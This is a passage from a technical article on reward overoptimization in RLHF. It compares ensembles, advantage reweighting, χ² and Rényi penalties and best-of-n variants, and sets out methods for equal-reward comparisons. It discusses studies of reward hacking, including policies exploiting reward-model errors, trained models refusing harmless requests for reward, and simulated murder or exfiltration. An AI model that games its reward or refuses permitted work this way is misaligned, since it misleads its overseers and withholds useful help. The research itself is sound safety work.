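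A narrower gap means more gold reward for the same proxy reward, so retraining does more than slow the policy down. But each round uses a different proxy model, so a score of 1.2 in round four isn't equivalent to 1.2 in round one. Comparing policies from different rounds at equal reward requires scoring them all with the same model.

The starting point of each round also mattered. The results above come from policies that restarted from the SFT model each round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it could not recover from its early overoptimization, and average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarted policies improved every round with data collected in the same way, so a better reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse one.

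### Do ensembles raise gold reward or slow the climb?

An *ensemble* scores each response with several reward models and combines their scores, so that one model's mistake has less influence. This might make proxy reward rise more slowly, which would delay overoptimization but help no more than early stopping would. Or it might select better responses, so that the same proxy reward comes with more gold reward.

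Averaging an ensemble of proxies reduces their error, but by less when the proxies share some of it. Suppose gold reward is normally distributed with variance 1, and each proxy adds a normally distributed error with variance 0.5 that is independent of gold reward. Averaging five proxies reduces the error variance to 0.1 if their errors are unrelated, but only to 0.3 if half of each proxy's error variance is common to all five.

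| Proxy | KL needed for a proxy gain of 3 | Gold gain at that proxy gain | Gold gain at 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 3.0 nats | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Five models, unrelated errors | 4.1 nats | 2.73 | 2.34 |
| Five models, half the error shared | 3.5 nats | 2.31 | 2.15 |

Optimizing against the ensemble takes more KL to reach the same score, but the resulting policy is better. Errors shared by the models limit the benefit, so even with infinitely many models, the gold gain in the last row would reach only 2.40 at a proxy gain of 3.

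Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies from the same pretrained model with different random seeds. They tried averaging the five scores and two more cautious ways of combining them, which were taking the lowest score and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. They tested these methods with best-of-n, using up to 12,500 samples, and with PPO. In some experiments they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

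With best-of-n, the ensembles ended with up to about 30% more gold reward than single models, or 75% more with noisy labels. Slower optimization can't account for this, since every version used the same number of samples. The cautious scores showed no overoptimization in that range, but the plain average did when labels were noisy. However, the percentages compare the ends of the curves, so they include any decline in a single model's gold reward after its peak.

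With PPO, the cautious ensembles reduced overoptimization but needed a KL penalty to prevent it. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably lower gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. Ensembles may therefore help PPO partly because they allow a weaker penalty to prevent overoptimization.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They pretrained five models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about the responses of optimized policies. For best-of-n on Reddit summaries, single reward models of the largest size gave an average win rate of 85.3% over the SFT model. An ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed reached 87.3%, and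 one that varied the pretraining seed reached 90%. Varying the pretraining seed probably helps because the models then share fewer errors.

RL still exploited errors that the reward models in the ensemble shared. On the helpfulness task, about 8% of responses in the preference data had a particular list format, and RL against the ensemble raised this to around half. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual consistency, the policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and ensembles helped little. All the reward models gave these changes higher scores, so no way of combining the scores could have penalized them.

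Eisenstein and colleagues also criticize Coste and colleagues for drawing their PPO reward–KL curves from measurements taken during each run. Partway through a run, a policy may have less reward than it could have at that KL, and longer training might find a better one. Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained a separate policy to near convergence for each penalty strength. The same caution applies to equal-reward comparisons that use intermediate checkpoints, since further training might have reached the same reward with less KL.

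### Giving less weight to doubtful updates

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single reward model and changes the RL update. GRPO-style algorithms sample a group of responses to each prompt and subtract the group's average reward from each response's reward to get its *advantage*. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error in the reward model does the most damage when it flips the advantage's sign.

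Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily that could happen. The last layer of a reward model computes the reward as $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is a vector of features of the response. Changing $w$ by a small vector $\delta$ changes the advantage $A$ by $\delta \cdot (h - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

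$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h \rVert}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by a weight of $1 - \epsilon/\Delta$. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If the first is at a distance of 2 from the average features, its $\Delta$ is 0.25 and its weight is 0.6. If the second is at a distance of 10, its $\Delta$ is 0.05 and its weight is −1, so the update makes it less likely even though its advantage is positive. The algorithm resets $\epsilon$ for every batch so that a fixed fraction of responses get negative weights.

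On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model, SignCert-PO won 60% of comparisons against human-written summaries, compared with 21% for the same algorithm without reweighting and 16% for the SFT model. It had the highest win rate in five of six combinations of model and task. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model on summaries, where it won 66.0%, compared with 66.9% for the unweighted algorithm and 78.3% for another mitigation. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by gold win rate, which a developer without a gold reward could not do.

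In the plots for the summarization task, gold reward under the unweighted algorithm peaked at around 100 nats and then collapsed while proxy reward kept rising. SignCert-PO finished with a higher gold reward than that peak. Moving more slowly along the same curve could not have achieved this, because the maximum would be the same. SignCert-PO's final gold reward was therefore higher than the unweighted run's gold reward at every proxy reward that run passed through.

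The method still depends on a KL penalty. Gold reward collapsed with or without the reweighting when the penalty coefficient was 0.001. The method also uses only the reward model's last layer, so it can miss errors the reward model makes with confidence, such as a strong preference for lists.

The same experiments cast some doubt on ensembles. Ono and colleagues included the version that subtracts the variance, and on the 1-billion-parameter model it won only 6% of comparisons, fewer than the SFT model it started from. They used three smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, whereas Coste and colleagues used five full-sized ones. But larger reward models did not improve the result on that task, so the difference in size probably does not fully explain the poor result.

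## Does a small KL divergence mean small side effects?

When two policies reach the same proxy reward, the one with the smaller KL divergence from the reference policy has less excess KL. It is not necessarily safer, because a model that has changed less can still have picked up as many unwanted behaviors. Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare different methods. Later work gives a stronger reason for doubt by showing that a policy can have almost no KL divergence and still get all of its reward from errors in the reward model.

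### Enormous reward for almost no KL

Take a response like Chan's adversarial sentence, which the reference policy gives once in a million times and the reward model mistakenly scores at 10,000, while other responses average 0. A new policy gives that response with probability $\epsilon$ and keeps the relative frequencies of all the others. If $q$ is the original probability, the KL divergence is

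$$\epsilon \log\frac{\epsilon}{q} + (1-\epsilon)\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-q}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the average reward rises by about 10 and the KL is only 0.006 nats. Users get the same answers as before 99.9% of the time, so the policy is hardly more useful.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and ask how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$. If the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward target and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL below the limit.

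Their proof raises the probability of rewards above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$. A fraction $c/t$ of responses then score more than $t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. The KL is at most roughly $(c/t)\log(1/P)$, where $P$ is the original probability of exceeding $t$. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/P)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. The table compares a power law, $P = 1/t^3$, with an exponential tail, $P = e^{-t}$, for $c = 10$.

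| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL, power law | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The average reward rises by about 15 in every row for the power law and by 10 for the exponential tail. A better policy could slightly reduce the KL for the exponential tail, but even the tilted policy needs 7.6 nats for a gain of 10. No tilted policy exists for the power law, because $Z_\lambda$ is infinite for every positive $\lambda$. The KL needed for any given reward under the power law can be arbitrarily close to zero, so all of a policy's KL counts as excess. Ranking these policies by excess KL would favour the one that relies on the rarest and largest errors.

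If the true value is light-tailed, its average must approach the reference policy's average as the KL approaches zero, so the policies in the power-law column gain almost nothing in true value as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. Filtering is also vulnerable if the error is independent of the true value and its tail is heavy enough compared with the true value's. A very high score then nearly always comes from one huge error on an ordinary response, so raising the filter's threshold brings the average true value back to its starting level, even though the filter's KL keeps growing.

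The opposite happens when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. If the true value also has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit.

The theorem shows that bad low-KL policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL are more likely to grow together, which leaves room for real improvement. They worry more about training that holds KL at a fixed value. A policy that already has a high reward can then gain the most reward by making its rare errors more extreme, and can give up quality elsewhere to keep KL at that value.

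### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, then used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but the Llama texts are the better test because they resemble what a reference policy would write.

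Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored about 2.2, but the Llama model would almost never write it, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A filter that keeps only the best response in about 630,000 would have the same KL but gain far more reward.

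These results are somewhat reassuring about those two reward models. But a sample of 30,000 would probably miss a response as rare as Chan's adversarial sentence, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. The experiments also measured the tail of the reward, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error.

Light tails don't rule out overoptimization either, since the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error there depended on the true value. In their example, the true value is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. But the proxy can overrate only responses with true values between −1 and 1, so they make up nearly all of those with very high scores. Keeping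 only responses with a proxy score of at least 6 gives an average true value of about 0.4, and a higher threshold can never raise it above 1. If the error were normal with variance 4 for every response, the same threshold would give an average of 1.3, and higher thresholds would raise it further.

### A guarantee that uses χ² instead of KL

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the premise that designers choose proxies that correlate with the true goal in familiar situations. In the paper's traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes when everyone drives normally, but self-driving cars trained to maximize it block the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway can move freely.

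Their definition requires the proxy and true reward to be positively correlated over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The definition excludes proxies that lack this correlation from the start, but it allows a proxy to be badly wrong in situations the reference policy rarely encounters.

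They then prove a lower bound on true reward that depends on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. Both divergences are averages over the trained policy's own responses:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right], \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right]$$

A response that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 6.9 to the KL average and 999 to the χ² average. In the power-law table, χ² rises from about ten thousand in the first row to a million in the second and a hundred million in the third, while KL falls.

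Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound. Let $G$ be the gain in proxy reward and $T$ the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. Then

$$T \ge \rho\, G - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

To see why, we can split the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The first part contributes $\rho G$. We know only the remainder's variance, $1-\rho^2$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far the policy can lower the remainder's average. Gaining $G$ requires a χ² of at least $G^2$, so the expression under the last root is the χ² counterpart of excess KL.

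At equal proxy reward, the guaranteed true reward therefore depends only on χ², which can rank policies differently from KL. The next table compares best-of-n with the tilted policy at the same average reward, assuming normally distributed proxy rewards and a correlation of 0.8.

| Policy | Proxy gain | KL (nats) | χ² | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
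| Tilted policy | 1.77 | 1.56 | 22 | −1.2 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 499 | −10.7 |
| Tilted policy | 3.24 | 5.25 | over 36,000 | −112 |

Best-of-16 has a larger KL divergence than the tilted policy but only a third of its χ² divergence, and only best-of-16 is guaranteed to improve the true reward. This is because best-of-n, unlike the tilted policy, limits how much more likely any response can become. However, the guaranteed gains are worst cases. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent normal noise, both policies gain 1.4 in true reward at the first proxy reward and 2.6 at the second. At 1,000 samples, the guarantees are so pessimistic that they are of little use for predicting the actual gain.

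KL and χ² both belong to a wider family, the Rényi divergences. The member of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at $\alpha = 2$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest factor by which any response has become more likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a family of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the reward, whereas limiting KL does not. In the paper's experiments with artificially heavy tails and with adversarial token sequences, higher-order penalties kept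 proxy and gold reward closer together than a KL penalty did.

### Actions and the states they lead to

The usual KL penalty compares what two policies would do in the same situation, so it can miss large differences in outcomes when each action affects the next situation. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and at each one the reference policy has a 0.1% chance of entering a state it can't leave. Raising that chance to 1% adds only 0.014 nats of KL at each step, but the probability of entering that state by the end rises from 10% to 63%.

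Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy visits each state or takes each action there. In their simulation of patients with diabetes, one policy took nearly the same actions as the reference policy, giving slightly less insulin, but left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. When a chatbot writes a single response and that response is treated as one action, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures.

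They tested penalties in five environments. Two were traffic control and glucose control. The third was a pandemic simulation whose proxy ignored the political cost of lockdowns. The fourth was a chatbot with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The fifth was a grid world in which a robot could stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato plant appeared watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. The occupancy columns give the better of two versions.

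| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

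Comparing occupancy helped considerably in the glucose, pandemic and tomato environments. The choice between KL and χ² made a clear difference only in the tomato environment. For the chatbot, the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation between KL runs, which was 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty by its true reward, and they compared the best policy from each method, not policies at equal proxy reward. The case for χ² in language models therefore rests more on the theory than on this experiment.

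Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximize their lower bound directly, which prepares a policy for the worst true reward with a given correlation. They also found that the earlier method had undertrained the network it uses to estimate occupancy, which learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. In the traffic simulation, the earlier method's policy spent about 0.04% of its time in situations that the reference policy never visited, while the new method's policy spent none.

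The new policies had much better worst-case rewards. In traffic, the worst case improved from about −19,600 to −268 standard deviations. But the true reward was lower in three of the five environments, including the chatbot, where it fell from 8.3 to 5.4 even though the proxy reward was higher. Protecting against every possible true reward can sacrifice a lot of the real one when the real one is fairly benign. In traffic and the pandemic, Liu and colleagues also tried assuming that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features. This gave up much less true reward in traffic and produced the highest true reward of all in the pandemic, but the worst case was far worse than without that assumption.

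### What a small KL can hide

A small enough KL divergence limits some side effects. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of $K$ nats can change the probability of any kind of response by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. That limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats, but 100 at 2 nats, so it no longer constrains the change. Even within this limit, rare failures can become many times more common. A failure that occurs in one in a million answers can rise to about 0.3% of answers at 0.02 nats, and to about three quarters of them at 10 nats.

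The direction of the divergence also matters. With the trained policy first, KL averages over the trained model's outputs, so it is more sensitive to new behaviour than to lost behaviour. With the reference policy first, it averages over the reference model's outputs, so it is more sensitive to lost behaviour. Here are three invented changes.

| Change | KL, trained policy first | KL, reference policy first |
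|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" falls from 5% of answers to 0.01% | 0.051 | 0.262 |
| A harmful answer rises from one in a billion to 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| One of two greetings rises from 50% to 99% | 0.637 | 1.614 |

A model that has stopped admitting ignorance has a very small KL divergence as usually measured, while the harmless new greeting has the largest KL in both directions. KL depends only on probabilities, so it can't reflect how much a change matters to anyone. It may still be useful for predicting side effects in ordinary training runs, as Shenfeld and colleagues found for forgetting.

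Averaging over prompts can also hide large changes. Suppose a model changes by 20 nats on ten prompts out of 10,000 and stays the same on the rest. Its average KL is 0.02 nats, the same as if it had changed by only 0.02 nats on every prompt. If the ten prompts are about drug doses, the model could be dangerous, yet its measured KL would be zero if the test set didn't include them.

Some researchers also average the KL over tokens, which can hide an important change. The KL of a whole response is the sum of the KL at each token, so a single 5-nat change in a 500-token response averages out to 0.01 nats per token, even if the changed token is the "not" in a warning.

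### Is best-of-n the best way to use the samples?

Best-of-n is close to the KL–reward frontier, but this doesn't show that it makes good use of an imperfect reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how much true reward best-of-n loses compared with a good target policy. The analysis assumes that the reward model has a root-mean-square error of $\epsilon$ on the reference policy's responses, and that the target policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy isn't too large.

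The smallest loss any method can guarantee is provably proportional to $\epsilon$, but best-of-n can lose an amount proportional to $\epsilon^{2/3}$ even with the ideal $n$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the two quantities are 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. Best-of-n can do worse because a larger $n$ finds better responses but also increases the chance of picking one that the reward model has scored too high.

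Their alternative uses a χ² penalty to separate the two. It weights each response by $\max(0, (r-\lambda)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the proxy reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\lambda$ makes the weights average 1. Above $\lambda$, the weight rises linearly with the proxy reward, whereas the tilted policy's weight rises exponentially. This method achieves the best possible rate, and extra samples don't weaken its guarantee. Huang and colleagues add that the tilted policy can fail to achieve that rate whatever the strength of its KL penalty. A policy with no excess KL can therefore be a poor choice for true reward.

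Best-of-n does nearly as well as the new method if the target policy never makes any response more than a modest number of times as likely as it is under the base model. This often holds when answers are either right or wrong, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. With 8,192 samples per question and a weak reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6%, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the new method 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The setup also gave the new method an advantage, because Huang and colleagues tuned its penalty but kept $n$ fixed for best-of-n.

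In 2026 Sriraman and Block argued that which method is better depends on how they are judged. Block also worked on the earlier paper. They proved that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, when methods are judged by win rate rather than average true reward. By win rate, the χ² method can be arbitrarily worse than a simpler alternative they propose.

The two results are compatible because the proof against best-of-n relies on rare responses whose true reward is very different from their score, and such responses hardly affect a win rate. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is disastrous, with a true reward of −10,000. It lowers the average reward by 1 but the win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Win rate is a reasonable measure of everyday quality, but a developer worried about rare, severe side effects has more reason to heed the 2025 result.

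Sriraman and Block's alternative picks at random from the top $1/M$ of the sampled responses, much like the quantilizers that Chan described. Its win rate also matches the best possible rate when $M$ is well chosen. Drawing more samples no longer makes overoptimization worse, because a response's probability can grow by a factor of at most $M$, instead of at most the number of samples.

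## How should an equal-reward comparison be run?

An equal-reward comparison needs a series of models from each method, with rewards that range from low to high. For RL, SFT and DPO, the series usually consists of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For best-of-n, it comes from varying $n$. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose one reward model, one set of held-out prompts and one set of generation settings. Use them to score every method, including any that never trained against that reward model.
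2. Spend the same effort on tuning each method.
3. Train each method with several random seeds and save checkpoints throughout.
4. Measure reward and side effects at each checkpoint, and plot side effects against reward with a separate curve for each run.
5. Find the range of rewards that the runs of every method cover, and compare the methods only within it.
6. Pick one or more target rewards in that range before looking at the side effects, then interpolate each run's side effects at those rewards.
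7. Report the difference between methods at each target with a confidence interval, and show the full curves beside it.

The generation settings include whether the model reasons before it answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. He tested whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task needed. With reasoning on, it gave the aligned answer about as often as a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. A side-effect curve measured in one mode may therefore be badly wrong for the other.

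Each method should get the same number of tuning runs, but the settings can differ, since a learning rate that suits one algorithm may be too high for another. The experimenter should judge all the runs by the same criterion, preferably the fewest side effects at the target reward, measured on prompts that are not used in the final test. Choosing the settings with the highest final reward favours fast learning, which may bring more side effects than necessary.

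Interpolation uses the two checkpoints on either side of the target reward $r^*$. If they have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and side effects $s_1$ and $s_2$, the estimate is

$$s(r^*) = s_1 + \frac{r^* - r_1}{r_2 - r_1}\,(s_2 - s_1)$$

Errors in the measured reward also affect this estimate. If side effects rise from 3 to 5 as reward rises from 0.9 to 1.2, an error of 0.05 in reward shifts the estimated side effects by about 0.33. To include this error in the confidence interval, one can resample the runs and prompts many times, repeat the whole interpolation each time, and take the middle 95% of the results.

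Three seeds are rarely enough. If two methods are equally good, one of them will come out ahead on all three seeds a quarter of the time. With six seeds, the chance that one method leads on all of them falls to 3%. Generating more answers from one trained model is no substitute for training with more seeds, because it doesn't show how much the result varies between training runs.

### Rewards on different scales

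The comparison needs a single scorer, because the rewards recorded in training logs are tempting to compare but can be badly misleading. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a Wikipedia search tool, and varied only the reward. One version gave 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Another gave partial credit for overlapping words. The third also gave partial credit, but gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format. The table shows the highest values each run reached during training with one of the seeds.

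| Reward used in training | Highest reward | Highest exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.216 | 21.6% |
| Partial credit | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| Partial credit with 0.1 for format | 0.358 | 20.5% |

The run with the highest reward had the lowest exact-match rate. Near the start of training, all three models matched the reference answer 4.5–4.8% of the time, yet their rewards were already 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113. Matching these runs at a reward of 0.2 would compare the model trained on exact match, near its best, with two others at a much earlier stage. Rescaling the rewards to a common mean and spread would not help, because the rewards measure different things. Jayadas and colleagues instead ranked the models by exact match on held-out questions, a measure that fits the task and applies equally to all three.

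### Which checkpoint?

If two methods' curves cross, comparing one checkpoint from each can favor either method, depending on which checkpoints are chosen. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. They used GRPO and RLOO, a similar RL algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the *other* attempts in its group. The table gives success rates on unseen tasks.

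| Checkpoint | GRPO | RLOO | RLOO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 150 | 69.8% | 79.2% | +9.4 |
| Step 280 | 83.4% | 86.0% | +2.6 |
| Step 460, each method's validation peak | 87.4% | 85.9% | −1.5 |
| Step 500, end of training | 81.1% | 87.6% | +6.5 |

Comparing the final models favors RLOO, while comparing the checkpoint from each method that did best on validation tasks narrowly favors GRPO. Each method had only one training run, so neither result is strong evidence about the algorithms in general, and GRPO's 6-point drop in the last 40 steps could be bad luck. *RewardFlow* (2026) reports a similar reversal on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. RLOO had the lowest success rate of three standard algorithms after 100 steps (16.7%) and the highest after 200 (41.4%).

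Picking the best checkpoint also inflates the score. Jayadas and colleagues evaluated each run roughly 18 to 31 times and chose its best checkpoint using the same questions as for the final result, as they acknowledge. If a model's true accuracy were constant and each evaluation had an independent error of about 1 point, the best of 18 scores would be too high by 1.8 points on average, and the best of 31 by 2.1. Longer runs therefore gain a small advantage from having more checkpoints.

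Plotting the full curve removes the need to pick a best checkpoint, but picking the first one to reach a measured reward of 1.2 still introduces a milder selection bias. That checkpoint is more likely than others to have been scored too high by chance, so its true reward is probably a little lower. Scoring it again on fresh responses corrects for this. Chen and colleagues did so for WebShop, a simulated shopping site, where they selected a 7-billion-parameter model using one set of evaluation seeds and tested it again on 12 unused ones. Its gain over the model it started from was 4.3 points in the first test and 4.2 in the second, so selection had inflated that result very little.

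### Gaps that come from the measurement

Once the rewards match, the side effects need to be measured just as carefully. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) measured how often versions of a 32-billion-parameter model committed murder or exfiltration in simulated scenarios. In one comparison, the average rates of two versions appeared to differ by 0.083, but the gap was 0.002 when both were measured together. The false gap was about twice their main method's misbehaviour rate of 0.040.

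They now run the models being compared in the same session where possible. Otherwise, they retest the original model in each batch and combine results only if its score has stayed consistent. Kaplan also ran the original model in every session, and its score varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. He also compared two independent samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. On the self-interest questions, these typically differed by about 3 points, so an apparent change of that size may be noise.

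The grader can also create a gap if its errors differ between models. Kaplan argues that an AI judge's biases cancel out as long as they are the same for both models. But de la Fuente and Conmy found that one of their earlier graders had flagged about twice as many murders as it should have, and that the error was larger for some versions of the model than others. A sample of the grader's decisions is therefore worth checking separately for each method.

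Rare behaviour needs far more data than most evaluations collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about this many independent replies from each model:

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

For rates of 0.4% and 0.9%, the result is about 4,000 replies, which matches Kaplan's figure. Replies to the same question, or to paraphrases of it, are not independent, and in Kaplan's data this multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. A threefold increase would raise the requirement to about 12,000 replies. Even a million replies to only eight different questions would be weak evidence of how the model responds to other questions.

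Two methods with three seeds and ten checkpoints each produce 60 models, so sampling 4,000 replies from each model would take 240,000 replies. Measuring reward at every checkpoint but testing thoroughly for rare behaviour only at those near the target reward needs fewer replies. Estimates of rare behaviour at the other checkpoints will be rough, and the plot should show that with wide intervals. A result of zero also needs an interval, because a model that misbehaves in none of 300 independent replies could still have a true rate as high as 1%.

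### Safer or only slower?

At equal steps, a slower method can look safer just because it has optimized the reward less. Speed can also explain an apparent benefit. On WebShop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained with their new reward led an otherwise identical run by 5.6 points after 100 steps and by 5.0 after 150, but by only 0.1 after 200, so they concluded that the advantage was "one of speed".

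The same question applies to a comparison of reward hacking in models that take both images and text. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately used a bad reward. It gave 5 points for one stock refusal sentence, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for anything else. Responses longer than 15 words lost half a point for every five extra words. They trained models with GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that limits each update differently. A much larger model then judged whether each response was reward hacking, such as refusing a harmless request.

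GRPO's hacking rate was 48–53% across model sizes, compared with 67–68% for RLOO. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% with 2 billion parameters to 45.5% with 8 billion. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. However, all three algorithms trained for two passes through the data, and in the training curves for the 2-billion-parameter models, GRPO gained reward most slowly and RLOO fastest. Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower hacking rate to its dilution of extreme rewards, "slowing both convergence and exploitation", which is consistent with GRPO hacking less only because it learns more slowly.

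For example, suppose one of eight responses in a group is the stock refusal, which scores 5, and the other seven score −1. RLOO gives the refusal an advantage of $5 - (-1) = 6$. GRPO subtracts the group average of −0.25 and divides by the group's standard deviation, about 2.0, so the refusal's advantage is about 2.6. With the same learning rate, RLOO could therefore push much harder towards the refusal, depending on how the optimizer rescales updates. Lowering RLOO's learning rate might make it learn as slowly as GRPO.

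Plotting hacking rate against proxy reward for checkpoints from all three algorithms would help to decide whether GRPO is safer or only slower. If the curves coincide, GRPO is only slower, and longer training would bring it to the same hacking rate. If GRPO's curve is lower at rewards that all three reach, GRPO is safer at equal reward. If GRPO has not reached the others' rewards, the experiment would need to run longer, unless GRPO's reward has permanently levelled off.

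The curves need not coincide, even though this reward favors hacking so directly. One model could give the stock refusal half the time and 40-word answers otherwise. Each answer scores −3.5, so the average reward is 0.75. Another model could reach the same average by cutting its answers to 15 words, which score −1 each, and refusing only 29% of the time. Two models that refuse equally often can also differ in how much they hack, because they may refuse different requests and the judge does not count a correct refusal of a dangerous request as hacking.

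The reward on the horizontal axis should come from scoring saved responses with the reward function, not from the training logs. Yao and colleagues' RLOO runs subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. If the logs include that penalty, RLOO's logged reward would be lower than its score from the reward function.

DAPO might provide better evidence than GRPO that an algorithm can be safer at equal reward. It had the lowest hacking rate of the three algorithms at 8 billion parameters. If it also gained reward faster than GRPO at that size, as it did at 2 billion, slower learning could not explain why it hacked less than GRPO.

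### Reward is an outcome of training

A more fundamental objection to matching on reward is that comparing only runs that finish with the same reward can select lucky runs of one method and unlucky runs of another, because both the method and luck during training affect the reward. If the same luck also affects side effects, the comparison is biased.

Suppose each method has two runs, one of which learns an exploit that raises both reward and side effects. Within each run, side effects grow in proportion to reward.

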